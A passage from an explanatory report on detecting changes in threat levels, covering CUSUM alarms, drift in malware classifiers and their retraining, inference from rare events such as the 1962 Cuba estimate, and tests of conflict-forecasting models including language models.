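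Multiple reporting could explain the whole rise only if each attack produced about eight times as many reports as in the spring. The Jiji article gives some indirect evidence from a survey by the MM Research Institute, in which breaches at providers of cloud services to businesses stayed below ten a month until the summer, began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 cases overall. Attacks on suppliers therefore became more common, and each of them can generate many reports. The rise probably reflects both more attacks and more reports per attack, and the daily totals cannot separate the two. A count of distinct intrusions could separate them, much as the CIA's model entered several reports of one event as a single item. The distinction affects the response, because customers of a single compromised supplier need to cut the connection, while a general rise in attacks changes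 the base rate for everyone.

The date an alarm gives for the change is uncertain too. The reporting rule allows companies three to five days after discovery to report a breach, and they may discover it long after it happened. CUSUM would date the change in the reports, which follows the change in attacks by an unknown delay.

### Clusters, calendars and misleading averages

The guarantees behind these detectors assume independent observations, and the Japanese reports show how easily that assumption can fail. Suppose every attack hits a supplier with five customers and so produces five reports, while the average stays at 6.6 reports a day. A day with 20 or more reports, enough to trigger the alarm by itself, would then occur about once every 22 days, compared with about once every 50,000 days if the reports were independent. The detector would be working as designed, but it would raise these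 alarms without any change in the level of threat because its model of a normal day is wrong.

Calendar patterns cause similar trouble. If companies file only on working days, an average of 6.6 filings a day means 9.2 on each weekday and none at weekends. The CUSUM for a doubling rises when a day's count exceeds 9.5. The weekday average is so close to that level that chance would push the CUSUM over its threshold much more often than planned. Holidays, military exercises and the harvest have the same effect on other indicators.

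When counts vary by day of the week or depend on the previous day's count, the usual solution is to build that pattern into the likelihoods. The detector then tests for a change using how probable today's count was for a Tuesday, or given yesterday's count. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, set up CUSUM this way, with probabilities that depend on the history so far. This weakens the guarantees. They note that for dependent data in general, there was no upper bound on the strictest measure of false alarms. A designer with a good record of quiet times can instead set the threshold by trial, running the detector over that record or over simulated data resembling it.

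Kuhn and colleagues also object to the false-alarm interval itself, because an average reveals little about the risk in any particular month. A detector could average about 1,000 days to a false alarm by raising one on its first day half the time and otherwise running for 2,000 days. A plain CUSUM behaves better, since its waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential. But a 1,000-day average still leaves a 3% chance of a false alarm in any given 30 days and 31% in a year, which might surprise a commander who expected three years without one. A stricter criterion limits the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of m days, given that none has occurred so far. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, proved that a limit of α on this probability guarantees an average interval of at least 1 + m × (1/α − 1). A 3% limit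 over 30 days therefore guarantees an average of at least 971 days, but an average that long does not guarantee any limit on the risk over 30 days.

### Short-lived changes and unknown levels

Lorden's calculation assumes that the new regime lasts until someone detects it, but many threats end sooner. A detector with an average delay of 28 days will usually miss a rise to 8 reports a day that ends after two weeks. A missile warning is useless if it arrives after the missile, even if the detector's average delay is short.

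Sokolov and colleagues argue that in such cases an alarm later than a fixed deadline should count as a miss. The designer would then maximise the probability of detection before the deadline, for a given probability of a false alarm, instead of minimising the average delay. They show that three familiar rules follow from the same likelihood argument, with different assumptions about how long the change lasts. Ordinary CUSUM allows the change to have started at any time in the past. A window-limited CUSUM allows only recent starting days. A finite moving average adds up the scores of a fixed number of recent days and never resets. The choice among them depends on what the designer knows about the duration. For a threat, that knowledge would have to come from outside the data, for example from the flight time of a missile or the length of an earlier raid.

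A more common problem is that the size of the change is unknown. If a CUSUM is tuned for a doubling but the true new rate is 8 a day, its score falls by about 1 a day on average, so it will detect the rise only by chance. Tuning for too small a rise does less harm. A CUSUM tuned for 8 a day, with the same 1,000-day interval, still catches a doubling in about 4 days, compared with 2.6 for one tuned for a doubling. Tuning for the smallest rise that would matter is therefore a sensible default. Another option is to estimate the new level from a sliding window of recent data and use that estimate in the scores, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) does.

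Sometimes nobody knows the old level exactly either. Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, in *A note on online change point detection*, studied that case. Their procedure splits the record at every possible day, compares the average before with the average after, and raises an alarm if any of the differences is too large for chance. The delay it achieves is proportional to

(noise / size of change)² × log(length of the old record / probability of a false alarm)

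and they proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, provided the old record is long enough for the size of the change. That proviso matters for threat data. With 91 days of spring reports as the old record, the estimated normal rate is itself uncertain, and a rise from 6.6 to 8 can never amount to more than about 5.2 standard errors, even if the new regime lasts for years. The threshold for which Yu and colleagues prove their guarantee already stands at about 7.7 standard errors on day 91, and it goes on rising slowly. The guaranteed rule would probably never notice the change. They did not try to make their constants small, and they advise setting thresholds by simulation in practice, which would help. The underlying limit would remain, since a short history can support only a coarse judgment about what is new.

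The procedure also takes more computation, because comparing every split means going back over the whole record each day, while CUSUM with known levels stores only one number. Adams and MacKay's algorithm in principle has the same problem, but it avoids most of the extra work by dropping run lengths whose combined probability falls below about 1 in 10,000.

### Many indicators at once

A warning centre usually watches many indicators. If it watches 200 and each detector gives one false alarm per 1,000 days, the centre gets a false alarm about every five days. Within months the staff will learn to ignore alarms.

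Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but moderately lengthens detection delays. To get back to one false alarm per 1,000 days for the whole centre, each detector must average one per 200,000 days. By Lorden's formula, the delay then grows from log(1,000) / D to log(200,000) / D, an increase of 77%. A doubling in one indicator takes about 5 days to detect instead of 3, and a rise from 6.6 to 8 takes 88 days instead of 50. *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (2022) belongs to a line of work that sets error limits for all the streams together rather than for each one separately.

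An attack in preparation would normally move several indicators, and combining them recovers much of the lost time. Suppose ten of the 200 rise from 6.6 to 8 together. If the centre knew which ten, it could add their scores and reach the 1,000-day threshold in about 5 days. If it had to allow for every possible group of ten, the threshold would rise by the logarithm of the number of groups, roughly 38, and detection would take about 32 days, still far fewer than 88. Knowing the group in advance therefore gives almost four more weeks of warning in this example. These figures assume that the ten indicators are independent apart from the attack. If they share a source, such as a single satellite or a single agency's reports, their evidence should be counted only once, and a fault in that source will look exactly like ten indicators moving together.

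## Detecting when a trained model has gone out of date

CUSUM and similar methods monitor a number, such as breach reports per day. A trained classifier is harder to monitor because it scores each file or network connection using thousands of features, with weights learned from past attacks. When attackers change their methods, those weights go out of date, but the scores look as confident as before.

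### How fast classifiers decay

Malware research has the best measurements, because researchers can collect and date the files. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. They trained several standard classifiers on the apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on later years without updating them. The table gives the results for one of these classifiers. F1 is a score, here out of 100, that combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the classifier catches).

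| Test period | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 (months held back from training) | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.5 |
| 2016–17 | 51% | 1.9% | 59.5 |
| 2018–25 | 64% | 1.3% | 47.2 |

The classifier missed far more malware but raised fewer false alarms. In an even mix of malware and harmless apps, about 97% of its alarms would be genuine in both the first and last periods. Analysts who checked only the alarms would see no change in the share that were genuine. They would receive 37 alarms where they used to receive 101, which looks like a drop in attacks.

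F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–22 and fell again from 2023 to 2024. Some of this variation comes from the collection, which has little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards, and F1 falls when malware is scarce even if the classifier works as well as before. But the miss rate, which does not depend on the amount of malware, also rose. Decay also varies between collections. On an older set of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, F1 for the same type of classifier fell from 86 to 67 and then levelled off at 68.

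### Three kinds of change

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, distinguish three changes that can make a classifier fail.

The classifier's inputs can change. Developers of all kinds may start using some functions of the phone's operating system more and others less, so the classifier receives combinations of features that were rare or absent in its training data.

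The base rate changes when a threat becomes more or less common. If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule can correct the classifier's scores. For example, if a classifier trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps gives an app a 90% chance of being malware, the corrected chance is 50% when only one app in ten is malware.

Finally, the correct label for the same inputs can change. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose measured features look exactly like those of harmless apps. The classifier will pass it, and this can happen without any change in the mix of inputs or the amount of malware. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls this kind of change harder to observe and more damaging, because the data can look the same even though the classifier's dividing line is now wrong.

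These categories overlap, since a new base rate also changes how likely a given input is to be a threat. Barbero and colleagues note that it can be extremely difficult to say how much of the error comes from each, and that security researchers usually call all of them concept drift. The distinction still matters for choosing a detector. A detector that compares new inputs with old ones will miss a change in what the inputs mean if the inputs themselves stay the same, and a detector that counts errors can detect that change only if somebody supplies the correct answers.

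### Counting errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the best-known error counter, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in 2004. After each decision the method receives the correct answer and updates p, the share of wrong decisions so far. The standard error of p after n decisions is

s = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

DDM stores p and s from when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus two stored standard errors, and declares drift at three. DDM then trains a new model only on the examples that arrived between the warning and the declaration. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

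Suppose a classifier has been wrong 5% of the time over 1,000 decisions, and its error rate then jumps to 15%. If the errors are evenly spaced, DDM warns after about 70 more decisions and declares drift after about 160. After 10,000 decisions at 5%, the warning would take about 220 more decisions and the declaration about 450, because the error rate DDM tracks is an average over all decisions since the last drift.

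ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, reduces this penalty. It keeps a window of recent right and wrong answers and, like the procedure of Yu and colleagues, compares the averages on either side of many possible splits. When a difference is too large to attribute to chance, ADWIN deletes the older part of the window. The window grows during long stable periods, and after a change it shrinks to the data that still apply.

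Gama and colleagues tested DDM on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, using models that predicted whether the price was above or below its recent average. On the final day, a model trained on the entire history had an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 12.5% for one trained on the last year and 10.4% for one trained on the period DDM selected, about 80 days. Over the final week, the error rates were 23.5% for the full history, 24.7% for the last year and 19.9% for DDM's selection. Both tests cover short periods in a single market.

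An electricity forecaster learns the right answer almost at once, but in security an analyst has to investigate to find it, and nobody investigates an attack that raised no alarm. If DDM received only the analysts' verdicts on alarms from the 2013–14 Android classifier, it would keep measuring an error rate near 3% while the classifier came to miss two thirds of the malware. An error counter therefore also needs correct answers for a sample of the cases that the classifier passed as harmless, which adds to the cost of monitoring.

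### Comparing new samples with old ones

Other detectors don't need labels for the new data. Simply flagging cases where the classifier has low confidence works badly, because its probabilities add up to 1 over the classes it knows, so a sample from an unknown class can still get a high score for the known class it most resembles.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, measure instead how far a sample lies from everything in the training data:

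1. A neural network learns to compress each sample into a few numbers, for instance 1,340 features of an Android app into 7. Its training pulls samples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It also requires that a second network can rebuild the sample from those few numbers.
2. For each class, CADE averages the compressed training samples to find a centre, and measures every sample's distance from it.
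3. It takes the median of those distances, and then the median gap between the individual distances and that median. With a constant scaling factor, this gap is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how spread out the class is.
4. For a new sample, CADE takes the distance to each centre, finds its difference from that class's median and divides by the class's MAD.
5. If the result is above 3.5 for every class, CADE treats the sample as drifted. It ranks the drifted samples by distance from the nearest centre, so that analysts can start with the strangest.

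Say a class has a median distance of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.4. A new sample at distance 3.0 scores 2.5 and passes. In a tighter class with a MAD of 0.2, the same sample would score 5 and fail. (The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so in the looser class a sample lying exactly on the centre also scores 5. The ranking puts it at the bottom of the list.)

To test CADE, the researchers hid one malware family or one type of network attack from training and checked whether CADE detected it. F1 averaged 96 on both Android malware and network intrusions, against 80 and 65 for an older method called Transcend. With a security company's Windows malware, CADE learned 10 families and scored 95 at spotting 160 others. These tests favour CADE because an entirely new family differs clearly from earlier ones. CADE did worse when training included too few early samples of two known families, and it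 flagged their later variants as new. The test counted these flags as errors, though an analyst might well want to see those variants.

Transcendent, the system of Barbero and colleagues, improves on Transcend. It borrows its statistics from conformal prediction, a method for attaching guaranteed error rates to predictions, and works alongside an existing classifier:

1. Choose a measure of how badly a sample fits its class. For a classifier that draws a straight dividing line, a sample close to the line fits badly.
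2. Compute this measure for a set of past samples with known classes.
3. When the classifier assigns a new sample to a class, find the share of past samples in that class that fit at least as badly. This share is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is below the class's threshold, reject the prediction and set the sample aside for a person or another system to examine.

If the classifier calls a new app harmless, but only 12 of 1,000 known harmless apps fit that class at least as badly, the p-value is 0.012. With a threshold of 0.05, Transcendent would reject the verdict. The designers choose the thresholds on old data to maximize F1 on the accepted predictions while rejecting no more than 15% of all predictions.

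In a test on about 259,000 Android apps, a classifier trained on 2014 data became worse than random in under a year. Two of the three versions of Transcendent kept F1 above 80 for two years on the predictions they accepted. Rejecting predictions based on the classifier's own probabilities barely helped. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. But their collection contains only about 140 apps a day. A service that received 10,000 a day and rejected the same share would have to examine more than 1,800 a day.

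Drift detectors have a base-rate problem too, because most samples have not drifted. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a network-traffic detector whose accuracy in one test, averaged across drifted and undrifted connections, was 84%. In a company's network, 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections had drifted after a month. If the detector were right about 84% of each kind there, it would flag about 7,700 connections, of which only one in seven would have drifted. Analysts would still have over 80% fewer connections to check than if they checked them all.

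### The retraining loop

The classifiers in *LAMDA* are frozen, but in practice operators usually update a model in a loop. The current model scores a new batch of files, and a selection rule picks some of them, often the most unusual or uncertain. Analysts label these as malicious or benign and add them to the training set, and a retrained model takes over until the next batch. *DRMD* (2025) describes modern malware detection as this loop, run monthly, combined with rejecting risky predictions.

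*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the loop recovers on 1.5 million Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, with the model updated monthly, and on Android apps from 2020 to mid-2022, with the model updated quarterly. The table gives the average F1 at the decision threshold where 1% of harmless files raise an alarm.

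| Updating method | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Model labels 10% of new files itself | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| Analysts label 1%, chosen to be as unlike one another as possible | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Analysts label 1%, chosen by a rule that balances doubt and variety | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Analysts label 10%, chosen at random | 86.5 | 81.4 |
| Analysts label 10%, chosen by the same balanced rule | 90.3 | 84.4 |
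| Analysts label everything | 91.4 | 86.1 |

Labelling a well-chosen tenth of the files recovered nearly all of the loss on Windows and most of it on Android. The Windows loss is probably somewhat inflated, because the two years' files came from releases with different sampling methods. When the budget was 1%, picking files purely for variety was worse than doing nothing, since a small batch of unusual files can pull the model away from ordinary cases. A drift detector's list of the strangest samples is useful for finding new attacks, but it may be a poor training set by itself.

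Analysts are still needed when a model labels files itself, because its mistakes on new malware become training data and the next model repeats them. Barbero and colleagues found that an Android detector of this kind held steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes a better self-labelling method but acknowledges that real labels may become necessary at some point. Minnei and colleagues found self-labelling useful as a supplement after analysts had labelled 1 or 2% of a batch and the model had learned from those labels.

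Labelling a tenth of the Windows files would mean labelling about 200 a day, but an average company can label only 80. That is about 4% of the files, and the balanced rule reached 86.5 with 5% labelled. Far fewer labels are enough when the drift is mild. *CITADEL* (2025) reports an F1 of 90 on one Android collection with only 50 labels a month. On two collections that each span more than a decade, the F1 scores were 77.6 and 44.9 with 400 labels a month.

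Labels also arrive late. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) set aside a month for retraining in their experiments, so a model trained on data through September is first used on files from November. An opponent who changes methods every two months would stay ahead of this retraining cycle.

A drift alarm does not prove that the retrained model is better. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) studied whether to install the retrained model in network intrusion detection. When the new model had learned from 512 examples per class and the old one from about 2,000, the new one was on average slightly worse if the traffic had not really changed. Giving both the same amount of data removed the deficit. With real drift, the larger sample improved the result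 by between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points, mostly through fewer false alarms. More sensitive change detectors did not lead to better decisions about which model to use. When 13 sequences of real traffic were replayed in time order, always installing the new model never did worse than never updating. Thirteen replays are too few to rule out that it sometimes would, but the results suggest that regular retraining is a reasonable default when the new model has enough data, and that checking it against the old one matters most when it does not.

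### When old methods return

DDM and sliding windows both discard old data on the assumption that it is misleading, which is right for an electricity market whose rules have changed. But in threat assessment, old data can become useful again, because an attacker can go back to an old method whenever it starts working again.

Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of old skills as it learns new ones. *SEED* (2026) notes that individual malware samples go out of date quickly, while families and their typical features persist, evolve and reappear. In *LAMDA*, ten families appear in every year from 2013 to 2024. The classifiers that partly recovered in 2019–22 had been trained only on data from 2013 and 2014, so some of what they had learned was apparently useful again, although the larger share of malware in the later years also raised their scores.

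Suppose, as an invented example, that a model trained on all past data catches 93% of attacks that use current methods and 90% of those that use an abandoned one. A model trained only on the last year's data catches 95% and 40%. If opponents chose their methods without regard to the defence, the recent-data model would catch more attacks as long as fewer than about 1 in 26 used the old method. But an opponent can probe the defence and choose the method it catches least often. Against such an opponent, the recent-data model catches 40% of attacks and the all-data model catches 90%, so a year in which nobody used the old method is no evidence that the old data can safely be discarded.

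Keeping old data also has drawbacks. Minnei and colleagues kept all of it in their experiments, but note that over a long deployment the old files can come to outnumber the new ones, which slows adaptation. A common compromise, called replay, is to keep a small stock of examples from every known family and mix them into each round of retraining. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work in which replay performed better than the alternatives. An operator can also leave the old model running beside the new one and raise an alarm if either flags a file. This fully preserves the old model's ability to detect threats, but if each model flags 1% of harmless files, the pair can flag up to 2%.

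## Rare events and changes in what is observed

The Android study had about a million apps for testing its classifiers, and Japan's regulator receives several breach reports a day, but a government that fears an invasion across a particular border may have no past case on that border. If the yearly risk of an attack there rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, a detector that counts attacks would register nothing until the first one, 20 years later on average, which is too late for a warning.

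### What fifty quiet years rule out

If the risk of an attack is r each year, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − r)^50. That chance is 61% at a yearly risk of 1%, but only 5% at a yearly risk of 5.8%. By the usual 95% standard, 50 years without an attack therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 5.8%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of years without an attack. A yearly risk of 5.8% gives a 45% chance of an attack within ten years. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

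Modest evidence should outweigh a record this limited. Suppose the only two possibilities are a risk of 1 in 200 a year and a risk of 1 in 20. The chance of 50 quiet years is 78% at the lower risk and 8% at the higher one, so the record favours the lower risk by a factor of about 10. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the higher risk would cancel out all 50 years. If an analyst instead had ten similar borders, all quiet for 50 years, the factor would be about 11 billion, and no plausible report could cancel it out.

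The data from all ten borders and all 50 years can be pooled only if the borders are alike and conditions stayed similar over that time. If a new government took power across the border 12 years ago, perhaps only those 12 years are relevant to the current risk, and they are compatible with a risk of up to 22% a year.

Modest evidence can change the estimated yearly risk of an attack without justifying a forecast of one tomorrow. Even if the yearly risk is 1 in 20, the risk on any given day is about 1 in 7,300.

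### Indicators and the few cases behind them

Warning systems rely on indicators that supply a steady stream of data, such as fuel deliveries, radio traffic or cancelled leave. CUSUM works well on these and can show within days that fuel deliveries have doubled. But working out what the doubling means requires a likelihood ratio, which has to be estimated from past attacks.

Suppose deliveries doubled before four of the five recorded attacks, and also double in 10% of quiet months. The likelihood ratio is then 80% divided by 10%, or 8. But four out of five is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 28% to over 99%, so the ratio could be between about 3 and 10.

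Analysts make up for the missing cases by reasoning about what an attack requires. An armoured invasion needs fuel near the border, whoever commands it. This supports a high numerator in the ratio, as long as the opponent doesn't find a method that needs less fuel. It doesn't help estimate the denominator, which depends on how often similar fuel deliveries precede an exercise or a bluff. Data on such cases are scarce. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), the study for SCSP and CETaS, reports that most conflict datasets hold a few dozen cases, when tens of thousands would be ideal, and that hardly anyone systematically gathers data on what calms a crisis.

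One of the better sources is the International Crisis Behavior project, which catalogues crises since the end of the First World War. It counts a case as a crisis if leaders perceived a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of military hostilities. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) gives the rates at which crises since 1945 grew into serious clashes or full-scale war. The last column of the table converts these rates into likelihood ratios relative to the average crisis.

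| What set off the crisis | Reached serious clashes or war | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A violent act | 61% | 2.2 |
| A verbal, political or economic act | 23% | 0.4 |
| A non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation | 19% | 0.3 |
| All crises | about 42% | 1 |

A mobilisation that opens a crisis is thus evidence against escalation, compared with other ways a crisis can open. Perhaps states make a show of force when they want to bargain and attack without one when they want to fight. (The first row is also partly circular, because a crisis that opens with violence is already partway to a serious clash.) Compared with ordinary peacetime, the same mobilisation would be alarming. Rao argues that the peacetime rate for all pairs of countries is almost useless, since most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about. The rates in the table cover only opening moves,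 so they give no ratio for a build-up that comes three months into a crisis.

### The estimate of September 1962

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate of the Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba. The estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American attack. It noted that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but judged that a missile base would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

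Sherman Kent, who headed the office that produced the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He wrote that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles. Observers had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information over six months, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have pointed to strategic weapons. Kent thought that two or three of those should have made anyone take notice, but none had arrived by 19 September. The analysts therefore turned to precedent. Soviet leaders had behaved carefully in earlier Cold War crises, which seemed to rule out such a gamble.

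Precedent offered limited evidence about whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. It had possessed medium-range nuclear missiles only since about 1956, and six years without a known deployment abroad are compatible with a yearly chance of deployment as high as 39%. The record of Soviet caution was longer, but it bore on Cuba only if Moscow saw the risk there as Washington did. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a review in the CIA's journal, finds no sign that anyone tested this assumption. Khrushchev reckoned that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational, so he could deploy them without becoming any less cautious than before.

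Kent defended the estimate by arguing that no method can predict when an opponent will make a dramatic mistake, and that analysts who always forecast the worst case lose their audience. Both points are fair, and missiles probably were the less likely possibility on the evidence of 19 September. The procedure for revising the estimate is harder to defend, because Kent's board reopened an estimate only when new evidence was firm and indicated a significant departure from the old judgement. Kent thought the reports that came in before 14 October justified only softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence or two about the new uncertainty, so the board left the text alone. Officials did receive the raw reports through another channel. The board should still have softened the wording, because the record behind the estimate was so thin, and the odds in the CIA's later replay of the case moved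 in the same direction.

### Forecasting wars

Researchers have tested forecasts of armed conflict more systematically than intelligence agencies have tested their own forecasts, at least in public. In the VIEWS challenge, described by Hegre and colleagues, 13 teams submitted 24 models. Each forecast had to consist of 15 to 1,000 sample values showing the spread of possible death tolls, because the most likely outcome in a tense but peaceful country is zero deaths, and predicting only zero would give no warning of possible violence. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and submitted their forecasts before that period began. They also produced forecasts for 2018 to 2023.

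The benchmark scores for those earlier years show what past violence can predict. The table compares the error of forecasting no deaths anywhere with the error of forecasting from each country's last 12 months.

| Year | Error when forecasting zero | Error using the last 12 months | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 14 | 40% |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 60% |
| 2020 | 32 | 21 | 33% |
| 2021 | 87 | 77 | 12% |
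| 2022 | 121 | 124 | none |
| 2023 | 54 | 50 | 6% |

In 2019 most conflict deaths occurred in wars already under way, and a country's recent history predicted its deaths well. By 2022 the escalations in Ukraine and Ethiopia dominated the score, and forecasts based on recent history did slightly worse than a forecast of peace everywhere. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most models did worse than a forecast of no change on common measures of accuracy.

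The elaborate models have not done much better. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported in February 2025 that the 12-month benchmark was leading the live rankings for countries and for map squares. The forecasting system in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* was among the closest challengers for map squares. It beat the benchmarks in 2018–23 with few exceptions, but by small margins. The paper reports that such systems identify the places at risk much better than they predict when violence will break out. It explains that data on poverty, politics and geography change too little from month to month to indicate timing, and that the only detailed data that do change quickly are usually records of past violence. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, by Blattman, Dube and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Colombia and Indonesia, where their models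 reliably identified the places with persistent violence.

In countries without recent conflict, forecasters need other evidence that changes quickly. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) used news. It sorted the words of more than four million newspaper articles into topics, based on which words tend to appear together. It then estimated conflict risk from the topics using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. An earlier draft by Mueller and Rauh reported that forecasting conflict in these countries is possible. However, the low base rate still limits how high the forecast risk can go. If war breaks out in 1% of peaceful countries each year, news with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the risk only to 9%, which may justify sending a diplomat.

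Published forecasts have anticipated some wars and missed others. PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?* reports that PRIO researchers later checked long-range predictions they had made in 2011. The predictions had missed the wars in Libya and Syria that same year but correctly anticipated one in Burkina Faso. The VIEWS system named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025). Its list of ten for 2026 does not include Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 135 successful strikes on 6 April alone in *Clionadh Raleigh on ceasefire deal after record number of strikes in Iran* (2026). The number of strikes does not settle where Iran will rank by deaths, but a government would have wanted warning of a war that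 intense.

### Language models and the 2025 verdict

Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, because data are scarce and individual leaders' decisions are hard to model. They expected AI to be more useful for tracking indicators and for working out the possible consequences straight after a shock. Their conclusion was an informed opinion rather than a measurement, based on a review of three years of literature and interviews with officials, academics and companies. They also cite reports that a company's AI had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but these are hard to weigh without knowing how many false alarms the system raised.

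Two tests from 2026 bear on whether the verdict still holds. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether conflict deaths in a given country would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that used eleven facts about the preceding 30 days but not the country's name.

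| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Regression on recent data | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 33 |
| Always predicting escalation | 33 |
| Llama 3.3, with three months of event counts | 25 |
| GPT-4o, with three months of event counts | 17 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least news coverage per conflict event, among them Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting. In effect, they applied a base rate to each country regardless of the month.

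The comparison is somewhat unfair. The regression had trained on earlier cases, while the models were asked whether deaths would exceed a recent level without being told that level, which nobody could judge from a country's name. The last two rows are more informative because the models received recent data there and their scores fell. But both models are old by 2026 standards. The regression was not very reliable either, since about two thirds of its alarms were false.

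Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested the leading models of the time on the Iran war, which began after their training data ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome. At 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, the researchers gave the models only the news published so far and asked 42 questions whose answers they could check later. The models often reasoned well about deterrence and military constraints, and at several early points some anticipated escalation before the fighting started. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors. They predicted quick containment at first, then shifted towards predicting a longer war as news came in.

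This seems to support the second use that Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended, working out consequences after a shock. It is weak evidence about predicting outbreaks, because the researchers picked the 11 moments knowing that each had mattered. A warning system has to pick out such a moment from thousands of quiet days in dozens of countries. The 2025 conclusion about the timing of new wars therefore still holds as far as published tests go, but those tests include no model newer than early 2026. Newer models may well interpret the evidence better, but it would still be hard to predict what a leader will do if the leader is undecided or is hiding a decision.

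### When collection changes the count

All these methods, from CUSUM to the war forecasts, take recorded events as their input. A recorded count is the number of events multiplied by the share that somebody notices. If a border force installs more radars and notices 60% of crossings instead of 30%, its recorded count doubles even if the number of crossings stays the same, and a detector will raise the same alarm as for a real doubling. If the sensors fail, the records will show no crossings, however many occur.

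The war data have this problem too. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, most conflict records come from news reports. The places and death tolls in them are reasonably accurate, but it is often hard to establish how much violence goes unreported. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language articles per conflict event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel, more than 200 times as many, though differences in the severity of events explain some of the gap. If a government expels foreign reporters shortly before an offensive, recorded violence may fall while actual violence rises.

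In 1962, collection on Cuba got worse at the critical time, which included Brenner's 38 days without U-2 flights over the island. Kent does mention aerial photographs from September that showed no missile sites, but a photograph is evidence only about the ground it covers. If a flight over a missile site would reveal it 80% of the time, a flight that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which is good evidence against missiles there. Without a flight, finding nothing has a ratio of 1, so it should not reassure anyone. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, from the CIA director's correspondence, notes that senior officials realised the new Soviet air defences on the island could shield later developments from detection.

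Data collection can also depend on the forecast. Suppose two border sectors each have 10 crossings a month. A patrol notices half the crossings in its sector, while local people report one in ten in a sector without a patrol. Software sends the only patrol to the sector with more recorded crossings so far, and in the first month, by chance, it goes to sector A. That month's records show 5 crossings in A and 1 in B, so the patrol stays. After a year the totals are 60 and 12, and A appears five times as dangerous, with each month's data seeming to confirm the forecast. If crossings in B then triple to 30 a month, B's recorded crossings rise only to 3, still below A's 5, and the patrol does not move.

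A gentler rule, which divides patrol hours in proportion to past finds, doesn't solve the problem. If all finds come from patrols, and the true rates are 12 in A and 10 in B, then A should get about 55% of the hours. But A's extra finds bring it more patrols, which bring more finds, and its share rises towards 100%. Simulations of predictive policing, in which software directs police patrols using records of past crime, have produced the same runaway effect. A warning centre would risk it too if it pointed its satellites wherever its indicators were already high.

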